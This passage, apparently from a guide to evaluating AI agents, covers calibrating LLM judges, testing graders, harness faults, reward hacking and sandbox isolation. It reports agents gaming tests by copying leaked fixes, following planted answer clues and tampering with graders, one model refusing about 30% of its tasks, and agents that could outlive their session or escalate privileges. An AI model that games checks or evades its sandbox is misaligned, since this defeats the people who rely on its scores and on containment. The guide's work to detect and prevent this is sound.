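A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. For the judge that passes everything, P_e is 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, the same as the observed agreement, so κ is 0. Another judge that catches 8 of the 10 failures but wrongly rejects 8 of the 90 successes also agrees with the experts on 90 trials.

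| | Passes everything | Catches 8 of 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's κ | 0 | 0.56 |
| Correct trials passed (*s*) | 100% | 91% |
| Wrong trials rejected (*t*) | 0% | 80% |

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a small pilot in which the judge was close to useless. Its labels for safety risk matched the author's 72.2% of the time, while a judge that always answered "no risk" would have matched 79.6% of the time. The κ was 0.14, and the judge found none of the 11 cases that the author had marked as risky.

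Kappa is hard to interpret when failures are rare. If experts find violations in 2 of 100 trials and the judge flags 2 different ones, raw agreement is 96% but κ is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions, reports similar results. One judge's κ with human annotators was 0.85 on whether the agent had read files it should not have, 0.37 on whether it had followed instructions, and −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that seldom occurred. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity, but a judge that misses the rare violations produces the same values, so κ alone cannot separate the two explanations. The counts behind *s* and *t* are more informative. For example, "caught 0 of 2" shows that the judge missed both violations and that two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

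### Correcting the score

Once the evaluator has estimates of *s* and *t*, the grader-error formula for code graders can run backwards. Solved for the true success rate, it gives

*p* = (observed score + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues adapted it to LLM judges and added a confidence interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

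Suppose experts label 50 trials, passing 40 and failing 10. The judge passes 36 of the 40, so its true positive rate, *s*, is 0.9. It rejects 8 of the 10, so its true negative rate, *t*, is 0.8. The judge then grades 1,000 new trials and passes 69% of them. The corrected success rate is (0.69 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or 70%.

The correction has barely moved the score, but it changes the uncertainty a great deal. Someone who treated the judge as perfect would report 69% with a 95% interval of about 66% to 72%. The interval that Lee and colleagues propose runs from 51% to 84%. Its width comes from this approximate variance, in which *o* is the observed score, *n* the number of trials the judge graded, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of labelled successes and failures:

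[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + *p*²·*s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *p*)²·*t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₀ ] / (*s* + *t* − 1)²

Grading more trials shrinks only the part of the variance with *n*, which is already tiny here. About half of the variance comes from the part with *m*₀, because *t* is estimated from ten failures. With 500 labels in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

Labelling more failures and fewer successes also helps. A rule from Lee and colleagues would split the 50 labels into roughly 31 successes and 19 failures. But the evaluator must find the extra failures without using the judge's verdicts, because sampling from trials the judge rejected would make *t* look better than it is.

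The correction can be unreliable when there are very few labels. The product-recommendation study had three negative labels for one of its catalogues, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration examples for each version it compared. The difference between two versions was 11.3 points according to the automatic scorer, 3.2 after correction, and 7.0 according to the study's main rater, which graded the answers directly. The correction also fails for the coffee brand's release gate. A gate that passes every faulty conversation has *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, which makes the denominator zero, so the true defect rate can't be calculated from its output.

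*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives a sounder calibration of a judge, which decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (*s* = 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (*t* = 0.968). The study then applied these rates to 65,704 pairs, assuming that they held throughout.

That assumption is riskier when a team compares two agents, because a judge, like a code grader, may make different errors on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this with biology exam questions answered by two small models. For one judge, *s* + *t* − 1 was 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. In one comparison, applying a single calibration to both models produced a corrected result that favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler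 recommends calibrating separately for each model until there is evidence that the rates match. The study used exam answers, not agent transcripts, but agents differ in style at least as much.

A team that has paid for expert labels may not need a judge. Lee and colleagues compared two uses of the same labels: calibrating a judge that then grades unlimited trials, and averaging the experts' verdicts. When *s* and *t* are equal and the true success rate is 50%, the judge gives the more precise estimate only if both exceed about 0.85. At other success rates, they must be higher still. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none met the threshold. The judge still has an advantage when the team wants to grade later versions of its agent without new labels, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

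### How closely judges match experts

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was an early test of a judge on long agent tasks. Agents tried to replicate 20 machine learning papers, and rubrics divided the work into 8,316 separately graded items. That was far too many for experts to grade every time, so OpenAI had people grade a smaller set of attempts and compared judges with those grades. A judge built on OpenAI's o3-mini model reached an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI considered it a reasonable substitute for a human grader. F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number, so it does not give the separate error rates that the correction needs.

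Several studies from 2026 report κ for each criterion, and the results depend heavily on what the judge has to decide. Judges tend to agree well with human labels on questions about what happened in a transcript. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do each other favours outside the intended workflow. Two of its authors labelled 50 transcripts and settled their disagreements without seeing the judge's labels. The κ between their labels and the judge's was 0.97 on whether the agent had carried out, approved, refused or ignored a request, and 0.92 on whether the other agent had asked directly. It fell to 0.83 on whether the favour was solicited or volunteered, which takes a little more interpretation.

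Agreement drops further when the criterion is open to argument. In *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), three judge models scored 200 transcripts of agents finding their way around a simulated New York. The judges agreed reasonably well on whether an agent was heading for its goal, but on how susceptible the agent was to manipulation, κ between pairs of judges was only 0.13 to 0.30. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which judge was right.

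Caban found the same division while surveying 55 papers on agent evaluation. He and three language models each recorded which agreement statistic every paper used and whether the paper used it correctly. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of κ that allows more than two raters), was 0.83 on the first question but only 0.54 on the second. The models also had to quote the sentence behind each answer, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the paper, so a judge's stated reason needs checking as much as its verdict does.

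*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested model judges on a much harder problem, predicting which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. A language model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 proposal pairs for which a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

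Other researchers' scores matched these labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and every other model was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the evidence that models do worse than experts is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the models. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort, and giving models the researchers' rubric helped most of those tested. A team that wants a model to judge a research agent's plans would have to show that its plans are easier to judge than these.

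### Order, length, repetition and a change of judge

In TASTE, swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders so that a preference for the first position would not favour either proposal. Averaging does not make the judge better at comparing proposals, and the models most affected by order still tended to score worst.

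They also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points, but the test covered only 18 pairs. The equivalent for the refund agent would be a judge that rewards a message for repeating the customer's words.

Zhang and colleagues note that a large literature covers two other biases, a preference for long answers and a preference for the judge's own outputs. One safeguard against self-preference is to choose a judge model that is not among the agents being tested, as *AgentLTL* did. In the product-recommendation study, the judge came from the same developer as one of the four models it graded and was slightly stricter on that developer's output, but the comparison covered only 14 items and the difference was a single item. A team can cheaply test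 its own judge for length bias by adding sentences with no new information to some graded messages and grading them again.

A judge may also grade the same work differently on repeated runs. When asked which statistic a paper used, the three models in Caban's survey gave the same answer in 95–100% of repeated runs. He contrasts this with Haldar and Hockenmaier's work on judges of open-ended writing, whose repeated ratings were almost arbitrary in the worst case. *AgentLTL* ran its judge five times on each transcript and used the majority verdict. This reduces random variation but doesn't correct consistent errors.

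Replacing the judge model can change a score even when the agent stays the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026) compared three judges with human labels of safe or unsafe on 390 conversations between simulated users and AI companions. Agreement with the human labels (κ) was 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.84 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.78 for GPT-4o. For the companion built on GPT-4o mini, people labelled 44% of the conversations unsafe, while the judges' figures ranged from 37% to 46%. A team that switched judges between two releases could mistake a gap of that size for a change in its agent. The team can avoid this by calibrating the new judge on the old labelled sample and using it to regrade the previous release's transcripts.

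### Three recommendations about judges

Anthropic suggests grading each dimension of a task with its own isolated judge rather than using one judge for all of them. It gives no data, but the idea is reasonable because a judge that has just marked an agent down for rudeness may also grade its accuracy more harshly. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) graded each subgoal of an agent's task independently and reports κ of 0.84 to 0.92 with a human rater. This shows that separate grading can work, but the study did not also grade the subgoals together, so the separation may have contributed nothing. It also counted ambiguous cases as agreements, which inflates the result. A proper test would keep the model, rubric and labelled trials fixed and change only whether the judge receives the criteria together or one at a time. Either way, agreement is worth reporting separately for each criterion, because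 an average can hide a range as wide as the one in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*.

Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide, so that it does not invent a reason, but again cites no comparison. The option makes most sense when evidence is missing, for example when the judge must check a statement against a refund policy that isn't in the transcript. The evaluator must then decide how to score the unknowns. Suppose a judge passes 60 trials, fails 20 and answers "Unknown" on 20. The agent's score is 60% if unknowns count as failures, 75% if the evaluator drops them and 80% if they count as passes. Dropping them is safe only if the undecided trials succeed about as often as the rest, and hard-to-grade trials may well not. Having a person grade them avoids the problem. A team can test whether the option helps by running the judge on its labelled sample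 with and without it, then comparing both the errors and the number of trials left undecided.

Direct comparisons of voting with single judges are discouraging. In theory, if three judges are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time, but the gain is smaller when judges share mistakes. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) had three models grade chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Against the human consensus, the individual judges' κ values were 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56, and the majority vote reached 0.74. Caban cites a preprint by Gurram in which three models together reached 0.43, while GPT-4o mini alone reached 0.57 and two human annotators agreed with each other at 0.84.

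Voting therefore did not beat the best single judge in either study. In the psychosis study it did beat two of the three judges, so it can reduce the risk of relying on a weaker judge when a team has no labels to tell which is best. A team with labels can pick the best judge and pay for one grading instead of three, but it should confirm the choice on fresh labels, because luck has probably raised the top judge's score a little on a small sample.

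### When experts disagree

All of these measurements treat human verdicts as correct, but people often disagree. In the study of the ordering agent, two annotators independently read the same 80 conversations. They gave the same verdict on 90%, but defects were rare, so κ was only 0.61. One annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common. Most of their disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. If expert labels are wrong 10% of the time, even a perfect judge will appear to make mistakes on 10% of trials, and the correction will adjust its scores in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts have resolved their disagreements before anyone applies the formula.

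A judge's measured agreement with experts depends on how evaluators resolve disagreements among those experts. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts looked for fabricated values in long agent transcripts. Their agreement with one another was 0.40, and the judge's agreement with their majority was 0.71. These figures don't show that the judge outperformed the experts, because a majority of four is more stable than any one expert's judgment. A fair comparison would also measure each expert against the majority of the other three.

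Selecting clearer cases raises agreement between human raters. Before any discussion or filtering, the TASTE researchers agreed with their colleagues on only 53% of comparisons, barely better than a coin toss. Discussion and a requirement of strong confidence raised this to 68%, and further selection raised it to 77% on the final benchmark. Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement on the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals. These steps make the benchmark a better test of judges, but they favor comparisons that people find relatively easy. A judge's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles contested proposals, where a second opinion would be most useful.

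The central argument of Caban's August 2026 paper is that even perfect agreement would not prove that a judge measures the right thing. Raters who work from the same distorted evidence can agree completely and all be wrong. For example, if the refund tool wrongly reports success, a judge and an expert who both read only the transcript will pass the trial, and κ will count this as agreement. The same problem arises if a simulated customer is more patient than real ones, because both raters are then grading a conversation that rarely happens.

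Caban also multiplies the validity of the tasks, the simulated users and the grading. In his illustration, losses of 30%, 20% and 25% leave 42% of the original signal. He rightly calls this a heuristic, since he defines the three quantities in different ways and their product has no clear unit. The argument about shared evidence does not depend on this calculation. In his survey, 26 of the 55 papers report no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover known problems, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field.

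Jaffe and Sherburn note that TASTE scores models against what experts prefer rather than how the research turns out. In their own benchmark, models and human experts choose experiments, a separate agent runs them, and the results determine the score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing time, though the estimated factor of 2.3 is uncertain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This does not overturn the TASTE result, because designing experiments with rapid feedback is a different task from judging written proposals, but it does mean that a model that disagrees with experts is not necessarily wrong. For a support agent, the comparable evidence is outside the transcript, such as whether the refund reached the customer's account and whether she had to write in again about the same kettle.

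## Testing a grader before trusting its scores

Comparing a grader with experts requires finished trials and people to label them. Before then, a builder can find many faults by running the grader on attempts whose correct verdict they already know. The table below lists checks for the kettle refund example. Only the last one needs trials of a real agent.

| Check | For the kettle | Error it can expose |
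|---|---|---|
| A reference solution passes | A script verifies the customer, refunds $60 and closes the ticket | The grader rejects even the known answer, or a tool is broken |
| An agent that does nothing fails | An empty reply | A false pass that takes no work |
| Deliberately wrong solutions fail | A refund on another order, or a cheerful message with no refund | A false pass on a particular mistake |
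| Correct but unusual solutions pass | The agent takes the order number from the customer's message and skips the lookup | A false fail caused by a narrow idea of success |
| Some agent passes eventually | No success in 100 trials | An impossible task, or a false fail that the other checks missed |

### Attempts with a known verdict

The reference solution should run inside the evaluation harness and use the agent's own tools. Writing the finished refund straight into the database would test the grader but not the refund tool. A pass shows that one route through the task works, but the grader may still reject other valid routes. In SWE-bench, for example, the developers' own fix passes however strict the tests are. The result also goes out of date when an outside resource changes, as in Terminal-Bench, so the check is worth repeating on a schedule.

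The original τ-bench shows why the do-nothing check matters. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%.

A better repair than deleting the impossible tasks is to require some evidence of a real refusal, such as a lookup of the booking and an explanation to the customer. Without those tasks, an agent that grants every request would look perfect. Anthropic advises testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't.

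A grader that gives a range of scores, rather than pass or fail, needs to be tested against more than one expected score. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, confirms that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline score.

Running an agent that does nothing reveals only the most obvious false passes. Testing the grader on wrong solutions reveals more. The most informative ones break one requirement and meet the rest, because a pass then shows which check is missing. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without completing any of them. Cole and colleagues look for such weaknesses by telling agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering work. In some trials, the agents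 have access to the grader's source code.

Some wrong solutions pass by luck. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a program that outputs a single digit, and *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes an agent that tried a hard-coded value. The guess failed, but it had a one-in-ten chance of passing. Testing the grader with one wrong digit won't reveal this weakness, because the grader will reject it, but counting the possible answers will.

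Correct but unusual solutions are the hardest to write, because the builder already has one way to do the task in mind. A colleague who has read only the task description is a better source of them, as in the SWE-Bench Pro repair, where engineers solved the edited tasks from their text alone. The check still covers only approaches that somebody tried, so it would probably have missed the airline loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found.

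### Tasks that no agent passes

Terminal-Bench provides some evidence for Anthropic's rule that a task no agent passes is more often broken than hard. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that no tasks remained unsolved after the maintainers repaired the faulty ones. Stronger agents may also explain part of this result.

The rule identifies which task to inspect first, but that task may have nothing wrong with it. In one OWE-Bench task, models design an electric aircraft. Fourteen models made 112 attempts, and only one design, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the top of the scale. If the pass mark had been set at that level, the other thirteen models would have scored zero, even though the task is sound.

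Zhu and colleagues also recommend checking whether agents succeed on difficult tasks but fail easy ones, which may mean the difficult tasks contain a shortcut.

### When the fault is in the harness

A grader can pass all these checks and still produce a misleading comparison, because the tools and prompts around the model also affect the score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* recounts an example from a talk by Marius Buleandra, an engineer at Anthropic. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis evaluation. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the newer model tended to limit how many rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the gain disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect.

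This is one anecdote, retold by a company that sells software for inspecting transcripts, and it omits the size of the remaining gain and the nature of the defect. It is still a useful warning about reference solutions, because a reference query that also returned few rows would have passed without triggering the defect.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, then reviewed transcripts with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to search for behaviour the user describes. On τ-bench, they had used an agent harness from the benchmark's official repository that includes sample conversations in the model's prompt. They found that these samples included tasks from the test itself. By then the runs were complete, and they discarded every result from that harness. The checks on the grader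 would not have caught this leak, because its verdicts were correct.

They also searched 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench (web research), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench for environmental barriers, such as a crashed browser or a missing software package, and instruction violations, such as a final answer in the wrong format.

| | Barrier, failed tasks | Barrier, successful tasks | Violation, failed tasks | Violation, successful tasks |
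|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56% | 2% | 67% | 45% |
| SciCode | 44% | 28% | 11% | 0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40% | 11% | 63% | 28% |

These figures do not show that barriers caused 40–56% of the failures, because an agent may hit a barrier on a task it would have failed anyway. Kapoor and colleagues say they could not test this without replaying runs with the barrier removed. On AssistantBench, the rubric flagged a barrier only when a run ended without a final answer, so this definition accounts for part of the gap between 56% and 2%. People checked samples of flags for three other rubrics and confirmed 87–100% of them, but they did not check the barrier flags this way or measure how many problems the tool missed.

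Some of the violations were also the evaluators' fault. AssistantBench's instructions required a blank answer when an agent could not find the information, but the harness's instructions required an answer marked as unsuccessful. Some agents therefore explained why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an answer.

### Passing without doing the task

An agent may also pass by finding the stored answer, copying a published solution or writing code that satisfies the tests and nothing else. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating when the agent ignores a clear expectation of honest work. Measured rates range from about 1% to nearly 80%, mostly because the studies measure different things.

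The highest cheating rates come from tests that plant an opportunity to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine current agents difficult assignments in ten categories. Most environments contained a clue to where the answer could be found. Noticing the clue did not count as cheating, but trying to follow it to the answer did, even if the attempt failed. Average rates across the categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. An agent's rate in one category was a poor guide to its rate in others. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never cheated in software engineering but always did in four other categories. Earlier models cheated less on matched tasks, even when they had found the opportunity, so a grader that was safe with last year's agent may need testing again with a newer one.

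*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Its judges classified 57% of final solutions as reward hacking. The rate fell from 71% on datasets of 100 rows to 48% on datasets of 100,000 rows.

Agents cheat less often when nobody has deliberately planted an opportunity to do so. In PostTrainBench, where agents train other models, auditors ruled that 11 of 90 runs had trained on test items or used a forbidden model. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues had language models read all 2,912 trials and checked by hand each finding they counted. They found exploit attempts in 38 trials, or 1.3%. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of any model, at 5.3%.

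When deciding whether to believe a score, the share of passes that involved cheating is more useful than the share of all trials. If an agent passes 10 of 100 trials and cheats in 5 of those passes, it has cheated in 5% of its trials but in half of its passes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) also counts only passing solutions, because a model too weak to pass anything would otherwise appear perfectly honest.

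### How well the defences work

Telling the agent not to cheat is easy but unreliable. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. These reminders reduced cheating substantially in some cases, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scored higher with the request for its own work. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning about valid methods lowered the rate by 6 points on average, but the rate rose 8 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

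Hiding the final tests works better. Cole and colleagues scored submissions both on examples that agents could see and on hidden cases. Scores on the visible examples were 18 points higher on average, and 35 points higher for Gemini 4 Argon, which would have risen from eighth place to fifth if only those examples had counted. Exploit attempts were rare, so cheating can explain very little of this gap. Most of it comes from solutions that fit the examples too closely, but hidden cases keep both problems from inflating the score. About one software attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden ones. Failing hidden tests is therefore poor evidence of cheating on its own, as *Countdown-Code* also notes.

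Hidden tests do not help if the agent can find the solution elsewhere. SWE-bench hides its tests, yet *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* describes an agent that found the developers' later fix in the project's history and copied it, including the comments. According to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a blog account of a research paper, one of the highest-ranked models scored 21 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro after researchers closed such leaks. That figure covers one model and is not an estimate of the typical loss.

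The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from the model developer Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used had leaked histories or solutions available online. Poolside removed the histories, ran a judge over its results, reviewed them by hand and reported no significant reward hacking. But it was checking its own models and gave no error rate for the judge. Removing the histories also doesn't stop agents from looking up solutions online. OWE-Bench prevents this by giving agents a stored copy of web pages from a fixed date and disabling other network access.

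A third defence is to run fresh checks after the agent has stopped. Cole and colleagues freeze the files that the task asks for and grade them in a separate, offline environment, with a clean copy of the checking code where the task supplies one. Attempts to tamper with the grader never raised a score. Only 8 of the 38 exploit attempts of any kind earned points, and setting those scores to zero lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points. These results are encouraging, but fewer than 38 attempts involved tampering, so a more determined agent might still tamper successfully.

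If a benchmark must allow internet access, the remaining defence against cheating is to review suspicious passes. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* reports that the most common loophole is finding solutions online. Its maintainers plan to run an agent judge over every passing trial and let submitters challenge the result. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), a judge that had not seen the auditors' rulings flagged 10 of the 11 PostTrainBench runs they had ruled to be cheating. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The judge missed one run because the record did not include the script that prepared the training data, so a better judge reading the same record would have had the same problem.

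### How many transcripts to read

Anthropic advises teams to read transcripts from many trials but does not say how many. The answer depends on how common the fault is and how often a reader recognises it. If a fault affects a share *f* of trials and a reader recognises it in a share *d* of the affected transcripts, the chance of missing it in *n* randomly chosen transcripts is

(1 − *f*·*d*)ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 5% of trials, someone who reads 20 transcripts and recognises every fault in them still has a 36% chance of not seeing it (0.95²⁰). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 transcripts, or 299 if the fault occurs in 1% of trials. Readers miss some faults, so *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* assumes that people recognise 80% of them and an automated scanner 50%. On those assumptions, ruling out a 5% fault rate requires finding no faults in about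 75 transcripts read by people or 120 scanned automatically.

The formula treats transcripts as independent, but faults often come from the task itself and can affect several of its transcripts. Suppose a team runs 20 tasks with five trials each, and one task has a fault that is visible in all five of its transcripts. A random sample of 20 of the 100 transcripts would miss that task 32% of the time. A sample of 20 made up of one transcript from each task would always include it.

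A team is more likely to find problems if it chooses transcripts deliberately. Failures on tasks that no agent passes may reveal an unfair grader, and surprising passes may reveal a shortcut. When a score changes between two versions, it helps to compare their transcripts side by side for the tasks whose result changed. Failures also need reading because they can have different causes. In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity transcripts, one model had used the submission tool to refuse about 30% of its tasks, and from the score alone these refusals would have looked like inability.

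### Automated review and its miss rate

People can't read every transcript when runs are long, so *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* tested whether language models could screen them first. Its scanners looked for four faults: answers the agent could access, tasks it could pass by guessing, unclear answer formats and broken tools. The researchers developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and compared their flags with human verdicts on another set from five benchmarks. They deliberately sampled more of the flagged transcripts and adjusted the results to account for this.

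| Fault | Missed by GPT-5.4 | Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Missed by both | Flags from either that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible answers | 30% | 58% | 25% | 37% |
| Guessable tasks | 7% | 56% | 7% | 58% |
| Unclear format | 75% | 55% | 39% | 30% |
| Broken tools | 26% | 83% | 22% | 15% |

The figures for broken tools are very uncertain because they rest on only ten confirmed cases. The scanners had trouble identifying broken tools because failed commands are common in normal work, and they could not always distinguish failures that were an intended part of the benchmark. In CORE-Bench, for instance, setting up software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often flagged setup difficulties as faults.

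The true miss rates may be higher than those in the table. The human reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading, which made them more likely to overlook faults the scanners had missed. However, the researchers made little effort to optimise either scanner, and newer models have since replaced both.

Even with these error rates, scanners can save a lot of reading. Suppose 5% of transcripts contain accessible answers. The two scanners together catch 75% of those and wrongly flag 20% of the rest, so about one in six flagged transcripts has accessible answers. For a 95% chance of finding an example, a careful reader would need to read about 17 flagged transcripts, compared with 59 random ones. This makes scanners useful for discovering that a fault exists, but finding none in the flagged transcripts is weak evidence that none exists, because the reader never sees the faults that both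 scanners missed.

Reading transcripts will not reveal a fault that leaves no trace in them, such as a scoring program that adds up the results wrongly. The known-answer checks catch some of these faults, and they should run again after every repair.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers use version numbers to determine what happens to old scores after a repair. If they change only the grader, they regrade the saved trials. If they change the prompt, the tools, the data or the agent's computing resources, they run the trials again, since the agent might have acted differently. A team can follow the same rule only if it has saved each trial's outcome, including the final state of the database, as well as its score.

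## Keeping runs separate

A saved database is useful for grading only if the trial that produced it began from a known state. Otherwise, Anthropic warns, leftover state can make several trials fail for the same technical reason, or raise scores by giving an agent information it should have had to work out.

### The life of an isolated trial

Two open-source evaluation harnesses automate most of this work. Harbor runs Terminal-Bench, and Inspect comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). An isolated trial of the kettle refund would go through seven steps:

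1. Build an image, which is a stored copy of the operating system, software and task files from which any number of identical environments can start.
2. Start a fresh container (a walled-off group of processes with its own files) or a virtual machine from that image.
3. Load the data: a $60 order, an open ticket and no refund.
4. Run the agent until it finishes or reaches a limit.
5. Copy out the transcript, the agent's files and the contents of the database.
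6. Grade what came out.
7. Destroy the environment.

Inspect gives each attempt its own environment even when the whole suite shares one definition, according to AISI's *Sandboxing*. Harbor deletes the environment after each trial unless the user changes a setting listed in its *Configs*.

An image needs a fixed version, because the contents behind a public name such as "python:3.12-bookworm" change whenever the publisher updates it. AISI suggests naming the image by its digest, a fingerprint that identifies one version. A fixed image can still be wrong for the task. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an agent that tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the program jq. The image contained a later version of jq without the bug, so the agent inferred that somebody had already solved the problem and looked for the published fix.

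A team can easily give an agent internet access by accident. Inspect blocks the network when it generates the container's configuration itself. If the team supplies its own configuration file, perhaps only to set a memory limit, that file replaces Inspect's entirely, and Docker lets the agent reach the internet by default.

An agent may leave a program running in the background after its last message, and that program could alter the evidence or reach the grader. A team should therefore stop the agent's container before copying the evidence and grading it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), in which agents build other agents, halts the agent's container before starting the evaluation environment, because the new environment appears at the same network address that the agent used while working. Harbor's *Artifact Collection* explains that, for tasks with a separate database container, Harbor can stop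 the agent's container before exporting the database. If a copy fails, Harbor records the failure in a manifest but doesn't fail the trial, so a team should check the manifest before blaming an agent for a missing file.

By default, Harbor's grader runs in the agent's environment. Since May 2026, it can also run in a separate environment, which Harbor (2026) presents as a security boundary and a way to avoid installing the grader's software during every trial. The separate environment receives only files copied from the agent's environment, so a grader that has to test whether a web server is still running would have to use the original environment, or the task would have to make the agent save enough to restart the server.

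A grader can also overwrite the agent's final state. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function resets the database, replays the reference solution to obtain the correct final state, and never restores the agent's version. The first score was unaffected because the function had already recorded the agent's result. But the researchers' harness scored each session again after it ended, and so graded the reference solution's work instead of the agent's. They had to compare the archived labels with corrected ones for 4,320 trials. Saving the agent's final state before running any grader would have prevented the mistake.

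### What each method resets

Containers are the usual choice, but they reset only what is inside them.

| Method | Restores | Leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh container | Files, installed software and running processes | The host machine's kernel, shared folders and outside services |
| Fresh virtual machine | The same, plus the operating system's kernel | Shared folders and outside services |
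| Database snapshot | Records, as they stood at a chosen moment | Files, running programs and emails already sent |
| Simulated service, restarted | The service's data and its log of requests | Everything the agent touched elsewhere |

All ordinary containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. Each virtual machine has its own kernel, including the small virtual machines that OSTechNix describes in a guide to Docker's agent sandboxes. This difference matters most when the agent might attack its surroundings. AISI warns that a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container, so running it as an ordinary user is not enough protection. Inspect supports both containers and virtual machines, and also has a "local" setting that runs commands directly on the evaluator's computer without isolation.

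For the refund agent, the database is a more pressing concern than an attack on the kernel, which is unlikely. Starting a fresh container doesn't reset a database on another server. The team can put a copy of the database inside the container, restore a snapshot before each trial, or build a new copy in memory. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts how two public benchmarks handle this. τ-bench's retail test loads fresh data for each trial, while WebArena, as a common browser-testing package runs it, uses the same web applications and accounts across trials. Each agent gets a separate browser session, but its shopping cart or forum post is stored in a database that other sessions can read.

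### How one run affects another

Leftover files are the simplest way for one run to affect another. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), a test of system prompts on scientific problems, the cloud provider sometimes reused a container for a later job and cleared only the working directory, so installed packages, temporary files and the home folder survived. A later agent could have saved setup time by using software that was already installed. *Scientific Agents* reports two cases in the logs of an agent listing directory contents, but no sign that any agent read another run's results. The researchers could not tell which jobs had shared a container because they had not recorded container identifiers. Logging the identifier for every trial takes almost no effort and would have given them this information.

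A folder shared with the host machine is riskier than a leftover file, because an agent that can write to the folder could edit the configuration for later trials and give them more privileges. Inspect therefore refuses such folders unless the user overrides the check.

#### Version history

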